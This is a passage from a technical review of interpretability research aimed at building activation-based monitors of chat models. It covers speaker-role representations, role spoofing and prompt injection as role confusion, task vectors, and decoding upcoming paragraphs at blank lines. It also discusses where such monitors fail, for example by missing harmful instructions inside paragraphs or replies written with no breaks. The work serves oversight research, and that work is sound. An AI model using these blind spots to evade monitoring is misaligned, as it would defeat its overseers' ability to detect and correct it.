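A monitor that follows segments may also need to track how they relate to each other. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to classify the relation between two spans of text, such as cause or change of topic. They mapped the labels of several theories, including RST, onto a shared set of 17 and tested 23 language models on text in 13 languages.

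The probes read attention scores, not the residual stream. An attention score measures how much one token draws on an earlier one. For each attention head, the probe received the highest score within the first span, the highest within the second, and the highest between the two. The best probe, on Aya-23-35B, reached about 58 per cent accuracy. DisCoDisCo, an existing system built for this task, reached 47.9 per cent when trained on all the data at once. In Aya-23-35B, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. Explanations and evaluations were hard to identify throughout. Relations that manage the topic were among the easier to identify, which is encouraging for a monitor that looks for topic changes.

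The comparison favors the probes more than it appears to. Separate DisCoDisCo models for each dataset scored 17.8 points higher than the combined model and outperformed every probe. The probes were also small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, so they could combine attention patterns in ways that the language model does not. Eichin and colleagues did not test this with an intervention.

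In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) intervened on the activations of a small model, GPT-2 medium. They gave it a choice of two endings. After "Bob is hungry, so", the right ending is "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry, but", it is "the canteen is closed". They then used activation patching, copying selected activations from the run with "so" into the run with "but" and checking whether the model switched its choice. They patched individual connections between attention heads and MLPs, using a fast approximation to rank the connections by importance.

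They measured success with the logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities:

faithfulness = (logit difference after patching) / (logit difference in the full model)

The difference is the logit of the right ending minus that of the wrong one. If it is 4 in the full model and 3.6 in the patched run, faithfulness is 90 per cent. Across 13 relations, about 200 connections reached roughly that level on average, while random sets of the same size restored almost nothing. A known circuit for predicting which name comes next levelled off at about 50 per cent, so part of the effect comes from components that are not specific to discourse. Circuits found with one annotation scheme also worked on relations from RST and a third scheme.

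This is good evidence that GPT-2 medium uses a small part of its network to follow connectives, but weaker evidence about how it handles ordinary text. Miao and Kan first fine-tuned the model on the task, after which it scored around 80 per cent. Every example also contained an explicit connective, which writers often leave out, as in the fund-raising letter that Mann and colleagues analysed.

### Who is speaking

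A chat transcript contains several cues to who wrote a passage. The most direct is the role marker, which consists of special tokens that chat software puts around each message and a word such as "user", "assistant" or "tool". *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that these token sequences differ considerably between model families. In its experiments, changing only the role marker around a piece of text changed how often models flagged an error in it. Position is another cue, since a system message normally comes first and the user and assistant then take turns. Group conversations often include names. Writing style also differs by role. Users tend to send short requests, assistants write tidy explanations, and tools return structured data.

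Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that to identify the current role reliably, a model only has to find the latest special token and read the role word after it, which a two-layer transformer can do. In ordinary training data, however, all the cues agree, so a model that infers the role from style will be right nearly every time, and training puts little pressure on it to learn the reliable method.

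#### When style and role marker disagree

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped passages of web text in each of five role markers in turn, for system, user, private reasoning, assistant reply and tool output. They then trained linear probes to identify the surrounding marker from a single token's activation. Because the wording of each passage was the same under all five markers, the probes could learn only from the marker.

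The probe was applied to middle layers of gpt-oss-20b during a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning tokens received an average probability of 85 per cent for "reasoning", against 3 per cent for the user's tokens and 5 per cent for the assistant's reply. With all markers removed, the reasoning tokens still scored 83 per cent. With the entire conversation marked as a user message, they scored 85 per cent for "reasoning" and only 2 per cent for "user". The pattern also held for user-style text marked as tool output. Across four models and 200 real conversations, this text received 76 to 88 per cent for "user" and never more than 20 per cent for "tool".

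Ye and colleagues conclude that these models represent sounding like a role and being marked as that role in the same way. Their results are also consistent with a weaker reading, in which the model keeps the two partly separate but the probe responds to both. The probe was trained on web text, which contains little that sounds like a chat model's private reasoning, so training didn't teach the probe to ignore that style. Ye and colleagues also say that the two are the same only up to overlapping projections. Under either reading, the output of a monitor that uses such a probe will depend heavily on style.

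These readings also depend on position. The probability for "system" fell steadily as a system message went on, and inserting more system markers made no difference. Ye and colleagues suggest this explains an earlier finding that instructions lose priority in long system prompts. The decline is also a problem for monitoring, because the reading changes within a single speaker's text.

Edelman and colleagues tested behaviour instead of activations by asking models whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one condition, they put the contents of several real messages into a single message, so the content suggested the wrong sender. In the other, they used random web text containing imitation role markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about the misleading content but failed on the imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 was wrong more often on the content.

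A toy model suggests how such differences arise. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations, and after ordinary chat training almost all its attention went to nearby content. After further training on examples with misleading content, its attention moved to the latest role word at the start of a message, but it did not distinguish real markers from imitations. If larger models behave similarly, extra training could change which cues a model relies on, and a speaker probe would need to be checked again afterwards.

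#### A mark on the assistant's own messages

Both of these studies changed the text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, also edited the activations, which gives the clearest evidence so far about how models use the speaker's role. They placed the same neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens in an assistant, user or system message and compared the resulting activations. The model had not written any of the descriptions.

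For each text and layer, they calculated a distance ratio:

R = D(user, system) / ½[D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)]

D is the distance between the activations of the same text in two roles. The ratio R is 1 if all three versions are equally far apart, and close to 0 if the assistant version is well apart from the other two. In Qwen3.8-27B, R was 0.98 for the input vectors of the three role words. For the text of the message, it was already 0.26 after the first layer.

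The researchers calculated the same ratio for the user and system roles. They counted a layer as marking the model's own messages if the assistant's ratio was the smallest in at least 80 per cent of held-out texts. Of 25 open-weight models, 13 had such a layer beyond the first third of their layers. Seven of these 13 could also identify their own messages when asked, but none of the other 12 could. This split would arise by chance with a probability of 0.004.

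In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others also lasted through the message, keeping 99 per cent of its size from the first third to the last. The difference between the user and system versions fell by half. When the only change was one ordinary word in an earlier sentence, 39 per cent of the difference remained. All of these messages were short, so the figures don't cover what happens over a reply of a thousand tokens.

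To test whether models use the mark, Li, Li and colleagues found the eight directions in each layer that best separated the assistant version from the user version. They then replaced an assistant message's values along these directions with those of the same text in a user message. When asked who had written an assistant message, Qwen3.8-27B normally gave "you" a probability of 0.77. After the edit, the rate of "you" was at most 0.07 in all seven setups, which covered six models. The reverse edit made models claim a user's message, closing between 9 and 126 per cent of the normal gap. Editing eight random directions had much less effect than removing the mark, and models still correctly answered simple multiplications and questions about the message's content.

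The same edits also worked in a number-guessing game with no questions about authorship. An earlier message announces that its writer has chosen the secret number, so the right move depends on who wrote that message. When the edits changed the model's role in the game, the change was always in the predicted direction. These models therefore use the mark for more than answering questions about authorship.

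Not every model has a speaker mark. Qwen3.5-27B lacks the one found in Qwen3.8-27B, though they share an architecture. The mark also depends on formatting. Qwen's chat template puts an empty reasoning block in assistant messages, and leaving it out of Qwen3.8-27B's input reduced the mark to 9 of the model's 64 layers, all of them early. The probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. A speaker probe should be trained and run on exactly the format that the deployed model receives.

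#### Longer and larger conversations

Style can become a weaker cue to the speaker within a dialogue because models copy the people they are talking to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models take over one side of existing conversations and compared their replies with the original speaker's. In 79 per cent of model and dataset combinations, the models reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the human had. Instruction-tuned models generally adapted less than base models but repeated more proper nouns. A probe that relied on the assistant's usual style might therefore mistake a closely matched reply for the user's words.

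In a two-party conversation, a model may be able to represent speakers relative to the current turn, without separate representations of "the user" and "the assistant". Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has distinct representations for the emotion at work on the present speaker's turn and on the other speaker's. If speakers are represented relative to the turn, a user's grief would move from the first representation to the second when the assistant starts to reply, and a monitor that read only the first would stop detecting it.

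When a conversation has more than two people, representing someone as "the other speaker" doesn't identify who is talking. The evidence on these conversations comes mostly from the behaviour of models that process speech. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) found that these models often fail to link utterances to distinct voices and instead rely on what a person would plausibly say. In *MSU-Bench* (2026), stronger models gave fewer "don't know" answers, and more of their errors came from choosing the wrong speaker. For Gemini-3-Flash, this accounted for about two-thirds of errors on the harder questions. *VoxPrivacy* (2026) tested pairs of turns, half of them spoken by the same person, and open-source models made a disproportionate number of errors when the speaker changed.

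A model can recognise voices accurately and still make mistakes about who said what. *Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026) gave a text model an extra input vector for each speaker's voice. With these vectors, the model scored over 97 per cent on a standard set of recorded voices, but 70.4 per cent on questions that required matching facts to the right person across several sessions. The best reference result on those questions was only 71.9 per cent, so most of the remaining errors seem to come from reasoning about who said what. None of these studies looked for the speakers in the activations, so whether a probe can distinguish five people is largely untested.

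### The current task

Work on how models represent tasks began with prompts made of examples. Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", then ends with "early" and a colon. The model has to infer that it should supply the opposite. Hendel and colleagues showed in 2023 that the activation at the last colon can stand in for the examples, as Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recount in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. If a researcher copies that activation to the colon after a new word in a prompt without examples, the model gives that word's opposite. Hendel and colleagues called such an activation a task vector. Todd and colleagues found something similar at about the same time. Their function vectors combine the outputs of several attention heads, and a researcher adds them to the residual stream instead of overwriting it.

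Both methods are interventions, so they show that the model can use the information, but they left open when it is present. Li, Campbell and colleagues ran two tests at each formatting token of such prompts in three sizes of Gemma 3 and compared the results. They tested whether linear probes could identify the task from the activation, and whether the activation still worked as a task vector when copied into a prompt without examples.

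The probes identified which of 14 tasks a prompt contained almost perfectly from any of the formatting tokens, once the prompt had given a full example. Some of this accuracy may come from vocabulary, since a translation prompt contains French words, but accuracy stayed high among tasks with similar words. However, the activations worked as task vectors almost exclusively at the colon just before an answer, usually in the middle layers. On most tasks, activations from the letter "Q", the letter "A" or the line break restored almost no task performance. The main findings held for three sizes of Qwen3.

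Task vectors improved as the prompt included more examples, except on two tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. On these tasks, a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. Li, Campbell and colleagues suggest that such tasks require keeping track of intermediate results, which may not fit into one activation.

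In tests of how long a task vector's effect lasts, one vector often supported all the answers when the prompt asked for the same operation on several words, but usually only the first answer when each word called for a different operation. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas before their answers, but copying only those vectors did not fully restore performance either.

Longer passages can also leave a usable trace in activations. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) measured how a passage that states a rule or supplies evidence changes the residual stream. Injecting that change restored the behaviour associated with the passage. The comparison was a matched change from a passage that neither stated a rule nor supplied evidence.

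These findings suggest that, in the running conversation, a probe might still detect the script repair task while the assistant is offering sympathy, even though no activations are yet driving the model to write code. The representation that drives the repair might form only at the start of the final reply. This extrapolates from single-word exercises, mostly in models without chat training. But a probe that detects a task shows that the task is in the context, not necessarily that the model is about to carry it out. This matters for detecting injected tasks, because a model can read an instruction and rightly ignore it.

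### Stored or recomputed

A transformer never revises its activations at earlier tokens, as *Curved Inference* (2025) explains. Later tokens draw on them through the stored keys and a matching set of values, vectors that each layer also computes from the residual stream. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats this cache of keys and values as the model's memory. At token t, an attention head produces a weighted sum of the cached values:

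output(t) = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value at token i, and the weight aₜᵢ increases with how well the key at token i matches the query at token t. The weights add up to 1.

It is an open question whether later tokens use attention to copy a stored result, roughly "we are repairing a script", from an earlier token, or to recompute the task from the pasted script and the original request. There may be many intermediate cases. A probe cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it could detect the task at every token of the bereavement exchange in any of them.

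There is good evidence that models store who wrote a message in the activations of later tokens. Li, Li and colleagues edited activations on the message, the formatting after it and the question that followed, but never on the role header or the tokens the model generated. The header was still "assistant", yet the model stopped identifying the message as its own. Its answer must have depended on information stored after the header rather than on rereading the header. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, the tokens that close the message mattered most. The question came immediately after the message, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would still use the stored information twenty turns later.

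Emotions may also depend on retrieval, as Sofroniew and colleagues suspect, and one of their experiments shows that a model can use emotion at earlier tokens when making a later choice. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and added an emotion direction only at the tokens describing some of them. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' Elo scores, which rate options by how often they are chosen, by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. However, the added emotion was artificial, and the choice came almost immediately after those tokens.

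The evidence on tasks points more towards recomputation. When a task vector disappears after one answer and forms again before the next, the model seems to be working out the task from the examples each time. Cases where one vector supported several answers are harder to interpret. The later answers could have drawn on the vector's trace in the cache, or the model could have used its correct first answer as an example.

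Retrieval through attention can also go wrong. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar et al., 2026) tested ten language models on short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. This makes no sense, but the models gave "apple" a higher probability than in a version that had mentioned only pears. Human readers show a similar effect. The paper treats attention as retrieval by similarity, so a similar item can interfere with the right one. If the user in the running conversation had pasted two scripts, the model might retrieve details of the wrong one when the header row was mentioned. A monitor could then register a task change that hadn't happened.

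Two interventions that leave the text unchanged would distinguish storing the script task from recomputing it. The user's fifth turn should be neutral, such as "Anyway, let's carry on", so that it doesn't give the task away. The outcome should be whether the assistant returns to repairing a script at all, because it could hardly produce a correct fix without access to the code.

| Intervention | If the task is stored | If the task is recomputed |
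|---|---|---|
| From the fifth turn on, block attention to the script, the request and the first fix | The assistant still returns to script repair | The assistant no longer knows what to return to |
| Replace the activations of the bereavement exchange with those from a matched conversation about planning a trip | The assistant moves towards planning the trip | The assistant still returns to script repair |

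The replacement has to cover the cached keys and values at every layer. The two bereavement exchanges should be word for word the same, so that they differ only in what they carry from earlier turns. Blocking attention to an equally long stretch of unrelated text would show how much damage the blocking itself does. A second control would swap in activations from another conversation about repairing a script, which should change little. If the model both stores the task and recomputes it, either intervention alone may have only a weak effect, and researchers would have to block attention to the original request while also replacing the later turns' cached keys and values.

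## What a model stores at a paragraph boundary

Two of the findings about speakers and tasks suggest that formatting tokens are a good place to read activations. In some models, the tokens that close a message matter most for identifying who wrote it, and task vectors work almost exclusively at the colon before an answer. The blank line between two paragraphs may be useful for similar reasons. Its activation can draw on every word of the finished paragraph before any of the next one exists, and the model has to choose the next paragraph's first word from it. A reading there could therefore contain a summary of the old paragraph, preparation for the new one, or both.

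### Gathering at punctuation

In some models, a comma carries meaning from the words before it, although it has almost none of its own. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested this on Pythia-2.8b with short stories. In one, John hates parties, Mark loves them, they get an invitation to a gala, and the model has to complete "John feels very". The researchers measured the gap between the logits of "excited" and "nervous", then patched in values from a version with the preferences reversed, keeping the attention weights fixed. Patching the preference phrases without their commas reduced the gap by 38 per cent, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37 per cent.

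The model also relied more on punctuation as distance from the preferences grew. When the story continued immediately after the preferences, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between, the ratio rose to 1.15. This is encouraging for a monitor of lasting facts, although sentiment is a very simple property and may be easier to gather at punctuation than a task or a persona.

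In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can still perform well when later tokens can attend to little earlier text except punctuation. They let Llama-3-8B-Instruct attend only to the first three tokens, the nearest 256 tokens, and all separators, meaning punctuation marks and line breaks. The model solved 77.2 per cent of school maths problems, compared with 77.8 per cent under full attention, and used 47 per cent as much cache. When the researchers replaced the separators with more nearby tokens, keeping the cache the same size, accuracy fell to 70.9 per cent. Tokens kept at fixed intervals were also a poor substitute for separators. The problem being solved probably fitted within the nearby tokens, so the separators were mostly needed to carry information from the eight worked examples in the prompt.

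Determiners such as "the" gather context, as blank lines and full stops do. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the activations at a single token. It did best with punctuation and determiners, and worst with nouns. By this measure, a "the" in the middle of a sentence holds about as much context as the full stop at its end.

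Not all models gather information this way. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on small logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they set the activations of full stops and question marks to zero, and in a second test they set everything else to zero. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's. Even the GPT-2 result partly reflects the layout of the puzzles, because the question mark comes at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Any token there would probably matter in late layers.

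Their swapping test avoids this problem. They replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different puzzle, then asked about a fact that only the other puzzle contained. DeepSeek answered as if it had read that fact about 60 per cent of the time when the swap was at layer 4, and about 20 per cent of the time at other layers. The swap had little effect on Gemma at any layer. Designers of a monitor would need to run a test like this on their own model before relying on activations at punctuation as a summary of the preceding text.

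### Decoding the next paragraph

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) studied what a model's activations at a blank line contain about the next paragraph. The researchers had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to a million texts from prompts that gave a document type, a title and a rough list of topics. They saved the activations at the blank lines and built two decoders, called ParaScopes, to turn them into text.

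The continuation decoder needs no training. It gives a fresh copy of the same model a prompt containing only a blank line, replaces the activations there with the saved ones, and generates up to 128 tokens. Anything in the output about the original topic must come from the saved activations.

The autoencoder decoder uses SONAR, a separate system that compresses a text into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can convert the vector back into text. The researchers used 100,000 examples to train a linear map that predicts the SONAR vector of the next paragraph from the saved activations. These activations are what the attention modules and MLPs in the last 12 of the model's 28 layers added to the residual stream. SONAR then converts the predicted vector into a paragraph.

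The researchers used a third model to turn each decoded paragraph and the real one into vectors, then scored each pair by cosine similarity. A language model also graded how closely their subjects matched.

| Source of the text | Cosine similarity to the real paragraph | Subject at least in a related field |
|---|---|---|
| Blank context, nothing saved | 0.20 | 4% |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43% |
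| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 | 76% |
| Regeneration with the full context | 0.82 | 99% |

Regeneration is a realistic ceiling, because a model that writes the same paragraph twice will vary the wording. The continuation decoder closes 37 per cent of the gap between the blank baseline and that ceiling, and the autoencoder decoder closes 56 per cent.

Three further baselines gave the model a blank context plus the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the real paragraph. With five tokens, similarity was 0.50, between the scores of the two decoders. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the blank line holds about as much information as five or more tokens of future text. How much information that is depends on the paragraph, because an opening like "In the meantime" reveals almost nothing about the topic, while one of their paragraphs begins "Understanding your migraine triggers".

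The decoders were much worse at details. Only 15 per cent of the continuation decoder's paragraphs and 3 per cent of the autoencoder decoder's shared even moderately specific details with the original, compared with 79 per cent for regeneration. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the autoencoder decoder described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while the continuation decoder produced a template with the placeholders "[Year]" and "[Location]". For the migraine paragraph, the continuation decoder wrote about sleep. In a monitoring system, the topic of such output is therefore more reliable than its details. The autoencoder decoder's invented details are more misleading than the continuation decoder's placeholders because they look complete.

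#### When and where the next topic appears

The timing test used Gemma-2-9B because it treats a full stop and a blank line as separate tokens, while Llama 3 merges them into one. The model wrote pairs of paragraphs on different topics, and the continuation decoder read each token within ten positions of the break. Over 20 topic pairs, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. In one pair, a paragraph about blockchain came before one about Mayan architecture, and similarity to the blockchain paragraph fell from around 0.5 to around 0.25 at the blank line.

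The figure after the break is partly trivial, since by then the model has written some of the new paragraph. The low figure before the break is also hard to interpret, because a decoder given an activation from the middle of a sentence will naturally finish that sentence, even if the activation also contains information about the next topic. The test shows when the model would begin the next paragraph, but information about that paragraph may appear in the activations earlier.

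In another experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues inserted blank lines in the wrong places. Similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45 when the blank line came five tokens early, far above the usual level before the break, and 0.31 when it came five tokens late. The blank line can therefore trigger the switch to the next topic, but the effect varied widely between texts, and the researchers don't consider it general.

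They also tested which of the model's 42 layers affect the topic of the next paragraph. The prompt asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. They combined the lower layers' activations from one version of the prompt with the upper layers' activations from the other, moved the dividing line up one layer at a time, and checked which topic the decoder wrote about. Layers 25 to 35 made the most difference and the layers below them made little, so a monitor for upcoming topics should probably read activations from about 60 to 80 per cent of the way up the model.

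Results for whole documents were weak. The researchers trained the same kind of linear map to predict an outline of the entire text from the activation at the end of the prompt. In 54 per cent of the predicted outlines, the subject was in a related field or closer, and only 24 per cent shared even minimal details with the text. For one text about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, the predicted outline was about small dinosaurs. Since the prompts named the title and topics, even the correct subjects may reflect the prompt.

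### Looking further ahead in stories

Paragraphs are a matter of layout, and a story can take several to reach its next turning point. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured distance in events rather than paragraphs. They asked four open-weight models of 24 to 32 billion parameters to "Write a long story", 500 times each. GPT-6 Sol marked 23,355 events in the stories and labelled each with one or more types of change: within a character, between characters, or in the outside world. On a sample of 30 stories, most of the human annotators agreed with 92 per cent of the events it had marked.

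Jung and colleagues used linear probes on the activation at the last token of each event to predict the labels of later events, and scored the probes by average precision. To calculate average precision, sort the cases by the probe's score from highest to lowest, find the share of true cases among those up to and including each true case, and average those shares. If the sorted list is true, false, true, the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. A probe that gives every case the same score has an average precision equal to the base rate, the share of all cases that are true.

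In all four models, the probes beat the base rate for at least the next four events. However, a story's text also gives clues about what will happen. A quarrel makes a reconciliation more likely, and anyone who has read the quarrel knows this. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of probe on text embeddings, vectors that a separate Gemini model computed from the story so far. These are the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels:

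| Model | Activations | Better of two text embeddings | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Activations scored 0.04 to 0.09 higher than text embeddings for the next event. They had no reliable advantage in any model from the second event on, and text embeddings scored slightly higher in Gemma at four events ahead. Most of what the probes found about later events was therefore available from the text alone. A stronger text-based predictor might also reduce the advantage for the next event.

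Jung and colleagues then steered two of the models by adding a direction to their activations at every generated token. The direction came from the probe for changes between characters. In OLMo, adding it at the second-highest strength raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At the highest strength, the changes were +26 and −33 points, but 7 of the 100 stories with the direction added contained no events. Steering also affected the other two labels, and a random direction of the same size lowered the share by 7 or 8 points.

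Neither steering direction gave the intended control at any strength in Gemma, where the probes had worked best, and at the two highest strengths every story became incoherent. The intervention covered the whole story, so even the OLMo result is only weak evidence about what the model uses at the end of an event.

### A plan or a correlation

Pochinkov and colleagues define a model as planning a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it, whatever the mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject this definition and cite the ParaScopes work as an example of it. Their counterexample is a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model needs no plan to continue the series.

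They set two conditions for planning: an internal representation must cause the model both to produce a particular later word or idea and to prepare the way for it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that has already represented "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a". Qwen3-14B passed this test. In rhyming couplets, when the researchers strengthened the features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen3 models ended the second line with that rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the models did little to prepare for the new rhyme, since the words leading up to it made it no more likely than the original words had.

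Models can also look ahead in a less demanding way. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish pre-caching, where a model computes something now because later tokens will need it, from breadcrumbs, where information that helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. They found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, features that mainly serve later tokens contributed less to predicting up to five tokens ahead than features that serve the next token did. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, at least over short distances. How far ahead a model encodes tokens may depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial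 grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded positions further ahead.

The most direct evidence about a line boundary comes from *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), which also used couplets. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models tested, a linear probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. Ma and Rui then copied the line break's activation from a couplet whose first line ended in "fear" into one whose first line ended in "fright", and did the same with four other pairs. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the rhyme of the couplet the activation came from 63 per cent of the time at the best layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did. Those models used the rhyming word itself, although the same information was available at the line break. With only five pairs, the 63 per cent figure is rough, but the difference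 between the models is very large.

The same could be true of ParaScopes. The continuation decoder does intervene on the model, and it shows that the saved activation can set the topic when the model has no other context. In the original text, though, the model can also attend to the prompt and every earlier paragraph. A better test would keep that context and replace only the blank line's activation with one from a text about to turn to another topic. If the next paragraph didn't change, the model would be getting its topic from elsewhere. ParaScopes also lacks the text-only comparison that Jung and colleagues made. A reader who had seen the prompt and the earlier paragraphs could often guess the next topic, so some of the 0.55 may only reflect how predictable the topic was from that text.

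A monitor can use a correlation without proof that the model has a plan. But monitoring matters most when the model is about to do something the text does not suggest, and a probe that has mostly learned what usually follows from the text will miss those cases. In the running conversation, it is easy to predict that the last reply will be about a missing header, because the user has just mentioned it. A useful monitor would also need to notice if the assistant was about to return to the bereavement instead.

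### Reading only the boundaries

The running conversation might contain 15 blank lines and turn endings among its 400 tokens. Reading only those takes less computation and leaves fewer chances for a false alarm, although 15 independent readings, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would still produce at least one false alarm more than half the time. The readings also come from similar tokens, so differences between words affect the scores less. A reading at a blank line comes before the paragraph it concerns, which could give a monitor time to stop the paragraph from being sent.

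The monitor mostly misses what happens inside paragraphs. ParaScopes can often recover a paragraph's general subject, but both decoders get most details wrong, so they are likely to miss a harmful instruction in an otherwise normal paragraph about Python. If the assistant's tone changes in the middle of a long paragraph, the monitor cannot detect the change until the next break. A one-paragraph reply has no break to read, and users can ask for replies without blank lines.

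The exact token also matters, as the emotion readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. Even the right token may be too little on its own. A single token was not enough for the reader model explaining Qwen3-8B's change of plan, and Chen and colleagues' model needed nearby tokens as well as separators. Where breaks are rare, a monitor could add readings at regular intervals, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that tokens chosen by position alone would carry less information about the preceding text.

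## Averaging activations over a whole turn

Averaging activations over a turn uses every token, whereas a monitor that reads only paragraph breaks relies on a few tokens to represent the rest. Der and colleagues average a model's activations over one user or assistant turn and train an SAE on these averages. Their turn-averaged SAE describes a turn of any length with about 128 features.

### From a turn to one set of features

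If a turn has n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, its mean activation is

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The mean has as many entries as a single activation, so the usual SAE design needs no changes. The encoder turns x̄ into feature values, the decoder rebuilds x̄ from them, and training reduces the squared distance between the two:

loss = ‖x̄ − decoder(encoder(x̄))‖²

Der and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, whose activations have 3,584 entries, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. Their main SAE has 32,768 features and takes activations averaged over assistant turns at layer 19, about 70 per cent of the way up the model. It was trained on 1.58 million turn averages from one pass through the data, while an ordinary SAE was trained on 266 million tokens from the same conversations. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*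 (2025) had already applied the same method to sentences, averaging activations over each of 430,122 sentences of models' written reasoning.

Averaging acts as a low-pass filter, which preserves slow changes in a signal and weakens fast ones. Suppose that in a 100-token turn about Python, the projection onto a direction for code is 1 at every token, while the projection onto a direction for the word "row" is 10 at one token and 0 elsewhere. The mean activation has a projection of 1 for code and 0.1 for "row". An SAE that reconstructs this mean from a limited number of features therefore gains more from a feature for code than from one for "row".

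Averaging doesn't remove surface detail that recurs throughout a turn. If a reply is one long bulleted list, the mean will clearly reflect the bullets. Wang and colleagues make this point about Mean-Chunk, their own version of the method, which averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They also trained an SAE called Cross-Chunk to predict the mean of a neighbouring chunk of the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so wording peculiar to one chunk helps little in predicting the other.

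### Why an ordinary SAE fails on the mean

A simpler approach would be to feed the mean to an existing SAE. Der and colleagues tested this by comparing reconstruction errors:

error = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x‖²

Here x is the original vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction. An SAE that always output zeros would have an error of 1.

| SAE | Active features | Error on turn means | Error on single tokens |
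|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 128 | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 128 | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 128 | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 64 + 64 | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The ordinary SAE's error more than doubles on turn means because they differ so much from the single-token activations it was trained on. Sparsity is probably part of the reason. Different tokens in a turn activate different features, so the mean contains weak traces of far more than 128 features, and an encoder that keeps only the 128 strongest loses the rest. The turn-averaged SAE does even worse on single tokens, where its error is higher than if it output all zeros.

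These errors are relative to the size of the activations, not to how much they vary. Since activations share a large common component, an SAE can have a low error and still miss much of what distinguishes one turn from another.

The nested and decoupled SAEs are attempts to keep both levels of detail. Both start from the fact that each activation is the turn's mean plus a remainder:

xₜ = x̄ + (xₜ − x̄)

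The decoupled version trains one SAE on the means and another on the remainders, then adds their outputs. The two SAEs have to share a limit of 128 active features, which raises both errors. More seriously, researchers cannot trace influence between the two sets of features, because adding the same vector to every token in a turn changes the mean but not the remainders. Changing a turn-level feature therefore has no effect on the token-level ones.

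The nested version is a single SAE with two training goals. All its features together have to rebuild each token's activation, and an inner half of 16,384 features has to rebuild the mean without help from the others:

loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − decoder(encoder(xₜ))‖² + α ‖x̄ − inner decoder(inner encoder(x̄))‖²

With α = 1, this performs nearly as well as the ordinary SAE on tokens and the turn-averaged SAE on means. However, only half the dictionary is available for turn-level concepts. The separation between turn-level and token-level features is also loose, because the inner features help reconstruct single tokens too.

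### Decomposing first and averaging afterwards

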